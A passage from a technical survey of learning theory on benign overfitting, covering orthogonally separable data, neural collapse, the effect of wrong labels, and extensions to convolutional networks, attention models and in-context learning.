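Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, derive an error bound, but only for correct labels. Their data come from two opposite Gaussian clusters, far enough apart that the training set is orthogonally separable with high probability. They stop training once the loss reaches a chosen level. In the first phase of training, smaller starting weights make the neurons align more closely with the average training example of their class, which differs from the true mean because it contains noise. With larger starting weights, the neurons can end up in a wider range of directions, including worse ones.

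The bound has one term for each effect, and Yeom and colleagues conclude that an intermediate scale is best. An upper bound alone can't prove this, because the actual error may be well below it, but their simulations show the same trade-off. They also found that an intermediate scale gave the best test accuracy for several deep networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

### Neural collapse

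The second phase also simplifies how the network represents its inputs. The last-layer features of an input are the outputs of the final hidden layer, which in a two-layer network are the m numbers φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩). In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern that these features show late in the training of deep networks and named it neural collapse. Min, Zhu and Vidal prove that two-layer ReLU networks with small starting weights reach a version of it on orthogonally separable data. The table compares the three parts.

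| Part | Usual account | ReLU network on orthogonally separable data |
|---|---|---|
| Features within a class | All features coincide in one point | All features lie on one ray from the origin, at different distances |
| Average features of the classes | As far apart as possible | At right angles to one another |
| Output weights | Point along the class averages | Point along the class averages after subtraction of the overall average |

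The first two parts follow from the limit of training for two classes. In this limit, all neurons in the positive cone point along v₊, so the features of a positive example are ⟨v₊, x⟩ times a fixed vector. In the example, the features of A are 1.5 times those of B. Negative examples activate only the other neurons, so their features are nonzero in other coordinates and orthogonal to those of positive examples. The features of the two classes become orthogonal at the end of the first phase, but those of each class collapse onto a ray only in the limit of the second.

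The differences from the usual account come from the inputs and the ReLU. A two-layer network has to compute its features from the inputs and can't remove all the variation within a class, whereas most earlier proofs treat the features as free variables that training can place anywhere. ReLU outputs are also never negative, so the angle between two feature vectors is at most 90°. For the output weights, the two accounts agree exactly if the classes have equal margins.

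When Min, Zhu and Vidal trained a network on pictures of the digits 0, 1 and 2, three directions described the features with a relative error of about 0.2%, compared with about 61% for the original pictures. The theorem also suggests that rescaling every feature vector to the same length would turn each ray into a point. Adding RMSNorm, a layer that does this rescaling, to a deep network made the features of each class collapse more strongly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

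### The limit for many classes

With K classes, orthogonal separability requires examples from any two different classes to have a negative inner product. The more classes there are, the weaker this separation has to be. Take one example from each class, rescale each to length 1, and suppose that all their pairwise inner products are at most −c. There are K(K − 1) ordered pairs, so the squared length of the sum of these vectors is at most

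K − K(K − 1)c.

A squared length cannot be negative, so c is at most 1/(K − 1). The limit is 1 for two classes, 0.11 for ten and 0.001 for a thousand. Vectors from the centre of a regular simplex (a triangle for three classes, a tetrahedron for four) to its corners reach this limit. At most d + 1 vectors in d dimensions can have negative pairwise inner products, so a thousand classes need at least 999 dimensions.

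Min, Zhu and Vidal state the looser bound 1/√(K − 1), which is 0.33 for ten classes and 0.03 for a thousand. The bound is correct, but no dataset with more than two classes can reach it.

Their theorem for more than two classes also needs a stricter condition on the data. If all examples are equally long, the cosines within each class are at least b and those between classes are at most −c, then 1/(cb²) must be less than 2K − 3. Together with the limit on c, this means that b² must exceed (K − 1)/(2K − 3). With ten classes, any two examples must have a cosine above 0.73 if they belong to the same class and below −0.059 if they belong to different classes. No arrangement can bring all the cosines between classes below −0.11. The theorem therefore covers only data whose classes form tight clusters, arranged almost like the corners of a simplex. Every neuron must also start fairly well aligned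 with one of the classes. Copying the starting weights from training examples and their labels ensures this. Min, Zhu and Vidal believe that the stricter condition on the data is unnecessary in practice and comes from their method of proof.

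## Can orthogonal separability hold when some labels are wrong?

Orthogonal separability cannot hold for both the true labels and a partly wrong version of them. Suppose the inputs are orthogonally separable under their true labels, and some but not all of the recorded labels are wrong. Then every pair of examples with one wrong label and one correct label violates the condition. If both examples truly belong to the same class, their inner product is positive, but their recorded labels differ, so the condition requires a negative one. If they belong to different classes, their inner product is negative, but their recorded labels agree, so the condition requires a positive one. Two examples that both have wrong labels still satisfy the condition, because their recorded labels agree exactly when their true labels do.

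The number of broken pairs is therefore k(n − k). With n = 100 and k = 10, this is 900 of the 4,950 pairs, or 18%. A single wrong label breaks 99 pairs. The count is zero only if no label is wrong or if all are wrong, and having all labels wrong only swaps the names of the classes. Phuong and Lampert allow an inner product of zero between examples with different labels. This does not change the count, because examples with the same label still need a strictly positive inner product.

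If a dataset is orthogonally separable, the label of the first example determines all the others, because the sign of its inner product with each other example shows whether the two share a label. At most two of the 2ⁿ possible labellings of the same inputs are therefore orthogonally separable, and one is the other with every label flipped. Near-orthogonality depends only on the absolute values of the inner products, so changing the labels does not affect it.

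The one exception to the short answer is when noise moves an input so far towards the other class that its inner products with the other inputs fit that class better. If the input's recorded label is also wrong, the recorded labels can be orthogonally separable even though the true labels are not. But a network can fit this wrong label without memorising anything, because the label agrees with the input's position.

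### What one wrong label does to training

In the previous section's example, A = (3, 0) and B = (1, 1) have label +1 and C = (−2, 1) has label −1. If B's label is wrongly recorded as −1, two of the three inner products, A with B and B with C, have the wrong sign for orthogonal separability. A linear classifier can still fit the recorded labels. For example, w = (1, −2) gives outputs of 3, −1 and −4 for A, B and C.

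With a wrong label, it is no longer true that a neuron can only gain examples of its own class and lose examples of the other. If a neuron with a positive output weight is active on both A and B, example A raises its response to B at a rate of 3g_A, while B lowers it at a rate of 2g_B, where g_A and g_B are the influences of the two examples. The influences are equal at the start of training, so the neuron's response to B grows even though B's label is negative. The response falls only when B has more than 1.5 times the influence of A.

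Neurons can also settle in more directions than under the correct labels, where there was only one for each sign of the output weight, apart from the dead cone. Early in training, neurons with a positive output weight that are active on A and B turn towards A − B, at −27°, where they are still active on B. Those with a negative output weight can end up at 117°, where they are active on B and C, or at 153°, where they are active only on C. Phuong and Lampert give this difficulty as the reason for their assumption. Unlike a linear neuron, which learns from every example, a ReLU neuron learns only from those on which it is active, so it easily gets stuck unless the data have a very regular structure.

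Min and colleagues may have seen a mild form of this in real images. They trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, after subtracting the average image. Most but not all pairs of images had an inner product with the right sign. Within about 2,000 steps, the neurons aligned well with the sum of the images in their class, but the alignment dropped when the loss began to fall. Min and colleagues conjecture that some neurons then had to fit images of the other class, for which the class sum is not the best direction.

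A wrong label can also make the data impossible to fit with a linear classifier that has no constant term. The examples (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 3) all have positive inner products with one another, so they can form one class. But (1, 1) is a quarter of the sum of the other two, so any such classifier that is positive on those two is also positive on (1, 1). If only the label of (1, 1) is wrong, no such classifier can fit all three. Nearly orthogonal examples are always linearly independent, so such a classifier can fit them whatever their labels.

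### Why the proofs divide into two groups

Frei and colleagues met the same obstacle in their proof for gradient descent. A small training step would certainly raise the margin of a new input if every training input, multiplied by its recorded label, had a positive inner product with the new input multiplied by its true label. This condition extends orthogonal separability to the new input. Wrong labels make some of these inner products negative, so the margin could fall if the wrongly labelled examples had enough influence. With 90 correct labels, ten wrong ones and inner products of equal size, the margin still rises as long as the average wrongly labelled example has less than nine times the influence of the average correctly labelled one.

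A proof that allows wrong labels therefore has to bound how much the examples influence one another's margins. Near-orthogonality makes this possible because each example's margin depends mostly on that example. Orthogonal separability gives no such bound. It lets a proof ignore these influences, but only if they all have the right sign.

This is why papers on memorising wrong labels, including both by Frei and colleagues and the one by Xu and Gu, assume nearly orthogonal data. Papers on orthogonally separable data study which solution training reaches when the labels are consistent with the inputs, and any noise they consider is in the inputs. Both groups of papers may use the word "overfitting", but only the first examines whether a network can fit a label that contradicts the rest of its class and still predict well.

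*Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) gives a weaker condition than near-orthogonality that also allows wrong labels. It applies to a linear classifier, the minimum-norm solution whose outputs equal the recorded labels exactly. For Gaussian noise, this classifier's clean test error can be arbitrarily small even if a small constant share of the labels is wrong, provided that μ is long enough. The condition allows a large variance in up to a small multiple of n directions. The variances in the remaining directions must add up to more than a multiple of n times the largest of them, and to more than a multiple of √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. If these variances are all equal, both requirements reduce to having more than a multiple of n remaining directions, whereas near-orthogonality needs about n². Like near-orthogonality, this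 condition depends on the spread of the inputs and not on the labels.

### How strong the signal must be

The two conditions also require different amounts of signal. The table compares them in the cluster model when the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate. The last column uses the worked example's n = 100 and d = 10⁷.

| Requirement | Squared length of μ | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Good prediction | well above √(d/n) | 316 |
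| Orthogonal separability under the true labels | above about 2√(d log n) | 13,600 |
| Near-orthogonality | well below d/n | 100,000 |

Orthogonal separability requires a squared length about 2√(n log n) times the scale at which prediction starts to work, or about 43 times for 100 examples. This is because every inner product must have the right sign, while a classifier can add up the inner products of a new input with all n examples, which largely cancels the noise.

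The next table shows the share of pairs with the wrong sign at different signal strengths, with and without ten wrong labels. The row with ‖μ‖² = 3,000 is the worked example. The last column gives the clean test error of the sum of label times input, with the ten wrong labels included in the sum.

| ‖μ‖² | Wrong signs, all labels correct | Wrong signs, ten labels wrong | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|
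| 300 | 46% | 48% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 42% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 17% | 29% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 13,000 | almost none | 18% | negligible |

At 1,000, the signs are not much better than random, yet the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Orthogonal separability is therefore far from necessary for good prediction in this model. A stronger signal removes the wrong signs that come from noise in the inputs, but not those that come from wrong labels, so the share in the third column never falls below 18%.

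At a squared length near 13,000, both conditions can hold on clean labels. All 4,950 pairs have the right sign in about nine out of ten datasets, and the strict near-orthogonality ratio of Frei and colleagues is about 4. Their theorem for linear classifiers requires a ratio of at least 3, which holds up to a squared length of about 22,000. In general, 2√(d log n) is less than d/n only if d exceeds 4n² log n. Pure noise needs a dimension of the same order to be nearly orthogonal.

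If ten labels in such a dataset are wrong, 900 pairs violate orthogonal separability, but the near-orthogonality ratio doesn't change. The maximum-margin classifier then fits the ten wrong labels and still predicts well. Harmless memorisation is therefore possible on inputs whose true labels are orthogonally separable, but the proof has to rely on near-orthogonality. If the squared length is well above 100,000, the true labels remain orthogonally separable, but the examples are no longer nearly orthogonal.

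### Noisy inputs and the best starting scale

Yeom and colleagues assume orthogonal separability in their study of starting weights, which uses data from two noisy clusters with every label correct. Networks with a smaller starting scale ε have to change their weights more, relative to their size, which Yeom and colleagues call stronger feature learning. Many researchers had expected stronger feature learning to always improve prediction.

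The orthogonal separability assumption applies only to the training set. A new input can have an inner product of the wrong sign with a training example, and it can even lie on the wrong side of the best possible boundary, so the Bayes error is positive. The assumption provably holds with high probability if the signal is strong enough. If d is at least a constant times log n, and ‖μ‖² is at least a constant times √(d log n), the training set is orthogonally separable with probability at least 1 − 4/n², which is 99.96% for n = 100.

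The proof multiplies each input by its label, which turns it into μ plus noise. The inner product of two such vectors has three parts:

- The signal contributes ‖μ‖².
- The noise of each example along μ contributes at most about ‖μ‖√(6 log n), for all examples at once.
- The inner product of the two noise vectors is at most of order √(d log n), for all pairs at once.

When ‖μ‖² is large enough, it outweighs the other two parts and every inner product is positive. If exactly one of the two labels were wrong, the first part would be −‖μ‖², and a larger ‖μ‖² would make a violation of orthogonal separability more certain.

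After the first phase of training, the neurons for the positive class act as one linear predictor on that class. The angle between this predictor and the noisy average of the positive training examples is of order √ε, so it shrinks as the starting weights get smaller.

To measure the effect on prediction, Yeom and colleagues consider the cone of all directions around the average example that are at least as close to it as the predictor is. They write the predictor's excess error over the Bayes error as the exact sum of two terms.

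The over-alignment term is the error of the best direction in the cone minus the Bayes error. The term is zero when the starting weights are large, because the cone is then wide enough to include μ. Very small starting weights shrink the cone around the average example so that it excludes μ, and even the best direction in it then has a higher error than μ.

The over-fitting term is the error of the actual predictor minus the error of the best direction in the cone. A larger starting scale widens the cone to include more bad directions, so the bound on this term grows. An intermediate scale balances the two terms best.

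"Over-fitting" here means that training on a limited sample with noisy inputs can select a worse direction than the best one available. The data contain no wrong labels for the network to memorise, and a large over-fitting term does not make overfitting "tempered" or "catastrophic" in the sense of Mallinar and colleagues.

### How far the theorem explains the trade-off

A simulation by Yeom and colleagues shows the trade-off. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on 50 examples in 128 dimensions, with a mean vector μ of length 1.5 and noise of variance 1, until the loss reached 0.05. The excess error was lowest at an intermediate starting scale and rose at smaller and larger scales. The size of the over-alignment effect can be estimated from the average of the positive examples. If there are 25 of them, their average lies about 56° from μ, and a classifier in that direction misclassifies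 about 20% of new inputs, compared with a Bayes error of 6.7%.

However, these data are far from orthogonally separable. The squared length of μ is only 2.25, and about 42% of the 1,225 pairs of examples have an inner product of the wrong sign. Yeom and colleagues deliberately left the condition out of the simulation to make it more realistic. For every pair to have the right sign in about 95% of datasets, ‖μ‖² would have to be about 64. At that strength, a classifier pointing along the average example would make fewer than one error in 10¹⁴ inputs. In this model, over-alignment therefore does measurable harm only when the signal is too weak for the theorem's assumption to hold reliably.

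The bounds are also loose. The over-fitting bound contains a term of order (‖μ‖ + √d)/√n, which can fall below 1 only if there are many more examples than dimensions. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but in the simulation this term is above 5 without counting the logarithm and an unspecified constant. The argument also requires the predictor to keep its direction while the loss falls. The proven lower bound on its alignment becomes very weak as n grows, and the evidence that the direction hardly changes comes from simulations. Finally, the theorem covers the linear predictor for one class used on its own, whereas the network's output on a new input can involve the neurons of both classes.

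The angle between the average example and μ connects this work to the results on near-orthogonality. The squared tangent of this angle is about d/(n‖μ‖²), where n is the number of examples averaged. Yeom and colleagues let ‖μ‖² grow in proportion to √(d log n), the rate that orthogonal separability requires, and find three cases. If d grows more slowly than n² log n, both the angle and the best starting scale tend to zero. If d grows at the same rate, the angle tends to a fixed value between 0° and 90°, and they expect the trade-off here. If d grows faster, the angle tends to 90°.

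Nearly orthogonal data have ‖μ‖² well below d/n, so the angle between the average and μ is always large. A large angle causes almost no errors if the signal is strong enough. In the worked example with correct labels, the average lies about 80° from μ, but the classifier still makes almost no errors because μ is about 55 times as long as the standard deviation of the noise in any direction.

### The experiments on images

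Yeom and colleagues also looked for a best starting scale in deep networks. They trained VGG19 and three sizes of ResNet, all standard image-recognition networks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the network's output by a constant c and divided the learning rate by c, rather than changing the starting weights. They prove that, with a suitable learning rate, scaling the output is equivalent to scaling the starting weights in networks that have no bias terms and whose output scales with a power of the weights. A smaller c then corresponds to smaller starting weights. The proof does not cover VGG19 as used in these experiments, because it included batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network.

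Each run used plain stochastic gradient descent for 80 epochs (passes through the training set), with batches of 128 images and no data augmentation, weight decay or learning-rate schedule. Yeom and colleagues tried many combinations of c and the learning rate, with three random starts for each, and compared only settings in which every run exceeded 99% training accuracy. For one of the networks on CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy was 53.57% at the usual scale, c = 1. It rose to 59.76% at c = 1/16 and fell again at smaller values. All four networks did best at an intermediate value of c.

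Tuning c helped more on harder data. Yeom and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN to produce pictures of ten dog breeds, and varied how many of the generator's random inputs were active. With more active inputs, the pictures were more varied and a poor choice of c reduced accuracy more. For one of these datasets, the best c did not change when they instead stopped training at the lowest validation loss. In a five-layer convolutional network, the best c fell as the network became wider or the training set larger, roughly in line with the theory's prediction of 1/(n²m).

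These results show that the starting scale can matter a great deal even when networks fit nearly all of their training labels. They do not test the condition on the data, because Yeom and colleagues did not measure the signs of the inner products between images. The condition would be very hard to meet for CIFAR-100, since the cosines between its 100 classes cannot all be below −1/(K − 1), or about −0.01. Yeom and colleagues also did not deliberately flip any labels, so the experiments do not show how the starting scale affects the harm from memorising wrong ones.

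## Do the results extend to convolution, attention and classes no hyperplane separates?

Researchers have extended the theory to small convolutional networks, simplified attention models and classes that no hyperplane separates. Most of the proofs still require the noise to have far more dimensions than there are examples. Some of the results are called "benign overfitting" even though they assume that no labels are wrong.

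### A signal patch and a noise patch

A convolutional network applies the same weight vectors, called filters, to every patch of an image. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a network on inputs with two patches of d numbers each. One patch carries the signal yμ, the label y times a fixed vector μ. The other is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction perpendicular to μ and zero variance along μ. The order of the patches is random. The network can fit the training labels by responding to μ or to the individual noise patches in the n training examples, but only responding to μ also works on new inputs.

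The activation is max(0, z)^q with q above 2, for example the cube of the ReLU, and gradient descent starts from small random weights. The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), ‖μ‖/(σ√d), which compares the typical lengths of the two patches. Up to logarithmic factors, there are two cases:

- If n · SNR^q is above a constant, the filters learn the signal and hardly memorise the noise. The test loss is close to zero.
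- If n · SNR^q is below a constant, the filters memorise the noise and hardly learn the signal. The test loss stays above a positive constant.

The training loss becomes as small as desired in both cases. With 1,000 examples and q = 3, the boundary is at an SNR of about 0.1, so the signal patch must be at least about a tenth as long as the noise patch.

This threshold comes from a difference in growth rates. Let a be a filter's response to μ, and b its response to the noise patch of one training example. Early in training every example has about the same influence, and the two responses grow at the following rates, ignoring constants:

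- signal: ‖μ‖² a^(q−1) / m
- noise: σ²d b^(q−1) / (nm)

The noise rate has an extra factor 1/n because only one example contains that noise patch, whereas all n examples share μ. A quantity a that grows at rate K a^(q−1) from a₀ becomes large after a time of about 1/(K a₀^(q−2)). The starting responses are proportional to the patch lengths. Dividing the time for the noise by the time for the signal therefore gives n · SNR^q. Whichever response becomes large first fits the labels, which lowers the loss and almost stops the other's growth.

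The data contain no wrong labels, so the theorem does not show benign overfitting in the sense used here. Cao and colleagues remark that adding flipped labels would not change their main message. But a network that has learned only the signal predicts the true class of a mislabelled example. To fit the wrong label, it would have to memorise the noise patch, and the conclusion that the filters memorise hardly any noise could no longer hold.

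### The ordinary ReLU and flipped labels

Kou, Chen, Chen and Gu (2023) extended the analysis to flipped labels and the ordinary ReLU. For the ReLU, the boundary of harmful overfitting lies where n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is about 1, according to *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2025), which itself studies the squared ReLU (q = 2). The table compares the boundaries, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its last column uses σ = 1, with n = 100 and d = 10⁷ from the earlier worked example.

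| Activation | SNR at the boundary | Squared length of μ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1/(nd)^(1/4) | 316 |
| Squared ReLU | 1/n^(1/2) | 100,000 |
| Cubed ReLU | 1/n^(1/3) | 464,000 |

The last row only illustrates the scaling. For q = 3, Cao and colleagues require d to be at least of order m⁴n⁴, which is above 10⁸ for 100 examples.

The ReLU needs much less signal because its slope is constant wherever it is active. The responses to signal and noise therefore grow in a fixed proportion, about n · SNR² to 1, and neither prevents the other from growing. On a new noise patch, the n memorised patches largely cancel and contribute only about √(n/d) times the response to a single memorised patch. The signal outweighs this contribution if n · SNR² exceeds √(n/d), which is the ReLU boundary in the table. On a mislabelled training example, the memorised noise can outweigh the signal as long as n · SNR²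 is below about 1. Between these two limits, the network fits wrong labels and still predicts well. In the worked example, this range runs from a squared signal length of 316 to 100,000, the same as for the plain sum of label times input.

### Flipping labels afresh at every step

When the signal is too weak for ordinary gradient descent, adding random label errors during training can help. Huang and colleagues start with a correctly labelled dataset. At every step, their method, label-noise gradient descent, flips each training label with a small probability, independently of earlier steps, and then takes an ordinary gradient step.

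When the SNR is at most of order 1/√n and d is at least of order n², up to logarithms, ordinary gradient descent on the two-patch data with the squared ReLU provably reaches an arbitrarily small training loss but has a test error of at least 0.24. Under the same conditions, label-noise gradient descent provably reaches a test error of at most 2 exp(−Cd/n²), where C is a constant, although its training loss stays above a positive constant.

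In the early steps, both methods memorise noise faster than they learn the signal. Ordinary gradient descent soon fits every label, so the loss vanishes and the signal stops growing. With fresh label flips, a well-memorised example causes a large loss whenever its label is flipped, and the resulting step weakens that memorisation. Huang and colleagues show that memorisation then fluctuates within a constant range. By their account, the signal continues to grow exponentially because the loss never becomes small enough to stop it. Learning the signal this way takes about 1/(n · SNR²) times as long as fitting the labels with ordinary gradient descent.

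In a simulation with n = 200, d = 2,000 and a flip probability of 10%, ordinary gradient descent brought the training loss close to zero but predicted poorly. With label-noise gradient descent, which uses fresh flips, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and the test accuracy kept rising. The dimension was far below n² = 40,000, so the effect can occur outside the range of the theorem. When n varied from 100 to 700 and the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10, label-noise gradient descent predicted perfectly for a wider range of combinations than the ordinary method. It also did better with a deep convolutional network on photographs with added high-frequency noise, and its advantage grew with the noise.

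A network trained this way does not interpolate, so these results show how to avoid harmful overfitting, not that overfitting is benign. Because the label flips change during training, the network cannot memorise them as it can the fixed wrong labels in the rest of the theory.

### Classes that no hyperplane separates

In the cluster model, a linear classifier can predict as well as any nonlinear one, so a network can succeed without using its nonlinearity. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies data on which linear classifiers fail. Class +1 consists of two Gaussian clusters centred at μ₁ and −μ₁, and class −1 of two centred at μ₂ and −μ₂. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and equally long, so the four centres form a square with each class at opposite corners, which is the pattern of the logical function "exclusive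 or" (XOR).

The origin lies midway between the two centres of each class, so no hyperplane can separate the classes. A linear classifier without a constant term assigns x and −x to opposite classes. They are equally likely and have the same true label, so the classifier is right exactly half the time.

Xu and colleagues flip a small constant share of the training labels and train the input weights of a two-layer ReLU network by gradient descent. With high probability, training proceeds as follows:

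- After one step, the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones, but its clean test error is close to one half.
- After a number of steps that hardly depends on n, it still fits every label, and its clean test error is at most exp(−c n^0.99 ‖μ‖⁴/d), where c is a constant. The assumptions make this tend to zero as n grows.

Overfitting is therefore catastrophic at first and becomes benign later. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before its accuracy on new data rises to near-perfect. Power and colleagues named the phenomenon in 2022, after seeing it in transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks.

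The first step produces the same classifier as in the worked example. Each neuron is initially active on a random half of the examples and moves along the sum of yᵢxᵢ over that half. When many neurons are averaged, the positive and negative output weights combine the ReLUs into a linear function, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z. The network's output is then roughly proportional to ⟨y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ, x⟩. This function fits the wrong labels here too, but because it is linear, it is no better than guessing on new inputs from XOR clusters.

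Better features develop from small imbalances in the starting weights. By chance, a neuron with a positive output weight is active on slightly more examples from one of the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ than from the other. If more come from μ₁, the neuron moves towards μ₁ and becomes active on more examples of that cluster, which reinforces the imbalance. A neuron with a negative output weight moves away from the correctly labelled examples of either cluster that activate it, so its movements along μ₁ largely cancel. Xu and colleagues prove that the average response to μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of training steps for the first kind of neuron, and about √(n/log n) times more slowly for the second. The positive neurons eventually respond mainly to μ₁ and −μ₁, and the negative ones mainly to μ₂ and −μ₂. Wrong labels are too rare to change this, and near-orthogonality lets the network memorise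 them.

The theorem requires a higher dimension than most results for two clusters. The signal must satisfy ‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d and the dimension d ≥ C n²‖μ‖², where C is a large constant. Together, these conditions require d to be at least of order n^5.02, or about 10¹⁰ for 100 examples even if C were 1. The guarantee also ends after √n steps, or ten for 100 examples, because the proof needs all examples to have nearly equal influence. The effect of longer training is an open question. In 100 simulated runs, smaller steps delayed both the fitting and the later improvement, but the gap between them remained. Xu and colleagues used no weight decay, a penalty on large weights that earlier work had found important for grokking.

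### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process an input as a sequence of T vectors called tokens, which can stand for words or image patches. Their central operation, attention, gives each token a weight and averages the tokens. Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, study the model

f(X) = s₁⟨v, x₁⟩ + … + s_T⟨v, x_T⟩,

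where the weight sₜ is exp(⟨p, xₜ⟩) divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The vector v scores the tokens and p determines the attention. Each input contains one signal token, which is μ₁ for class +1 and μ₂ for class −1, and at least one token of Gaussian noise. The two signal vectors are perpendicular and equally long. As in the cluster model, a small share of the labels is wrong.

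Magen and colleagues prove that gradient descent can overfit benignly after two steps, if the step size lies in a narrow range and the SNR is a sufficiently large multiple of 1/√n. Attention is uniform at the start. After the first step, the model predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, so the mislabelled examples have the largest losses and dominate the second step. This step shifts their attention to their noise tokens, which v can use to fit the wrong labels. On new inputs, attention still favours the signal token. In a simulation with n = 200, d = 40,000 and 5% wrong labels, the model fitted all labels after two steps and predicted well. With a smaller step size, it needed about 150 steps.

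They also analyse the solution with the largest margin for a given size of v and p. It overfits benignly if the SNR is above a multiple of 1/√n. If the SNR is below a smaller multiple, it still fits all labels but has a clean test error of at least 1/16; they prove this lower bound for inputs with two tokens. Comparing norms explains the threshold. If v fits the correctly labelled examples through the two signal tokens, its squared norm is about 2/‖μ‖². If it fits every example through a noise token of squared length d, its squared norm is about n/d. Using the signal requires a smaller norm for a given margin only if ‖μ‖² exceeds about 2d/n.

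The proofs for fully connected networks require ‖μ‖² to be well below d/n, whereas the attention result requires it to be above a multiple of d/n and sets no upper limit. The model can still fit a wrong label when the signal is strong, because it can shift attention away from the signal token in that example. Only the noise tokens have to be nearly orthogonal, not the whole inputs.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, find almost the opposite when training changes only the attention. Their vector v is fixed and points towards the correct classes. Each input has a token with a strong signal for the true class, at least one with a weak signal for the wrong class, and others with weak signals or only noise. The model can fit a wrong label only by attending to a token with the wrong class's signal. If the SNR is well above 1/√n, attention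 moves to the strong signal in all examples, so the model predicts well but does not fit the wrong labels. Overfitting is benign if the SNR is well below 1/√n but above about 1/d^(1/8), which is possible only if d is well above n⁴. A weaker signal is enough here than for Magen and colleagues because training doesn't have to align v with it.

Good prediction then comes much later than fitting, so this model also shows grokking. The proof allows a training time proportional to exp(1/(n · SNR²)), which for n · SNR² = 0.1 is a factor of about 22,000. Simulations with 20 examples, 20% of them mislabelled, produced all three outcomes:

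| d | Length of μ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 80% | 100% |

They also trained only the last attention layer of pretrained models, using data with 10% of the labels wrong. On a dataset of news topics, the training loss was close to zero for every sample size, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% with 20 examples to 77.6% with 1,000, evidently because of the wrong labels.

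### Vision transformers

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, train a more complete attention layer, with separate matrices for queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much attention each token pays to the others, and the values determine what it contributes to the output. An input again has one signal token and several noise tokens, one of which has a much larger variance than the rest. The test loss tends to zero if n · SNR² is above a constant, and stays bounded away from zero if n · SNR² is below a constant.

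The required dimension d is very large. The queries and keys must have at least about n² · max(SNR⁴, 1/SNR⁴)/ε² coordinates, where ε is the target training loss, and d must be at least about n²/ε² times that number. At the threshold, where SNR² is about 1/n, d must therefore be at least of order n⁶/ε⁴, and with 100 examples n⁶ alone is a trillion.

The training labels are all correct. Magen and colleagues object that, without label noise, such a theorem cannot show whether interpolation conflicts with good prediction. However, Jiang and colleagues do show when a transformer relies on irrelevant patches instead of the signal. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends the same conditions on n · SNR² and the size of the queries and keys to training against worst-case changes to the input.

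### Wrong labels in a prompt

A transformer can also learn from labelled examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Frei and Vardi (2024), in *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context*, ask what happens if some of these labels are wrong. Here n is the number of examples in the prompt. Their simplified transformer has no softmax and predicts the class of a new input x from the sign of

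⟨(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n, Wx⟩,

where W is a matrix learned in advance from many other classification tasks. Each task follows the cluster model with its own random mean vector and no wrong labels.

The theorem concerns the maximum-margin W, which gradient descent approaches. If the number of training tasks is at least of order d and their signal is strong, W behaves much like a multiple of the identity matrix. The transformer then applies nearly the same plain sum as in the worked example. If the query repeats an input from the prompt, the model outputs the label the prompt gave for it, even if that label is wrong. On new inputs, it predicts almost as well as possible. Frei and Vardi illustrate this with a list of countries and capitals that contains some errors. A model that overfits benignly would repeat the errors for the listed countries but give the right capitals for others.

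Up to logarithmic factors, the result holds if d is much larger than n and ‖μ‖² is well above √(d/n) and well below d/n. The plain sum works under the same conditions. Because the bound is for random prompts, where the noise can cancel, d doesn't need to exceed n². The noise rate can be any fixed value below one half.

Frei and Vardi do not cover training tasks with wrong labels, and they doubt that the same approach would work there. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) describes experiments that measure memorisation and prediction separately, with up to 40% of the prompt labels flipped and the query labels left clean.

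### Which assumptions recur

The table compares the dimensions that suffice for the proofs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors and treating the noise rate and target loss as fixed.

| Setting | Does the model fit wrong labels? | Dimension d |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution, cubed ReLU (Cao and colleagues) | The data contain none | m⁴n⁴ |
| Convolution, fresh flips (Huang and colleagues) | No | n² |
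| XOR clusters (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | n^5.02 |
| Attention, trained scores (Magen and colleagues) | Yes | n² |
| Attention, fixed scores (Sakamoto and Sato) | Yes, in the benign case | n⁴ |
| Vision transformer (Jiang and colleagues) | The data contain none | n⁶ at the threshold |
| In-context learning (Frei and Vardi) | Yes, those in the prompt | n |

All these models assume Gaussian noise and a signal that has the same direction in every example of a class or cluster. Except for the in-context result, the theorems also require d to be at least of order n², so that the noise in different examples is nearly orthogonal. The XOR theorem shows that benign overfitting does not require a linear rule, and the attention theorems show that whole inputs need not be nearly orthogonal if the model can separate signal from noise within each input. This separation is unusually easy in the patch and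 token models because the signal has its own patch or token, which in most of these models contains no noise.

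## What happens when the input dimension is not far larger than the sample?

When the input dimension d is not far larger than the sample size n, interpolation usually leaves some error on new inputs, though the error can be tiny once d is several times n. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved results for both ends of the range, d = 1 and d of order n², on a simple task. The true label is always +1, and each training label is wrong with probability η, whatever the input. They took the task from Mallinar and colleagues, who had observed tempered overfitting on it in a three-layer network with ten-dimensional inputs.

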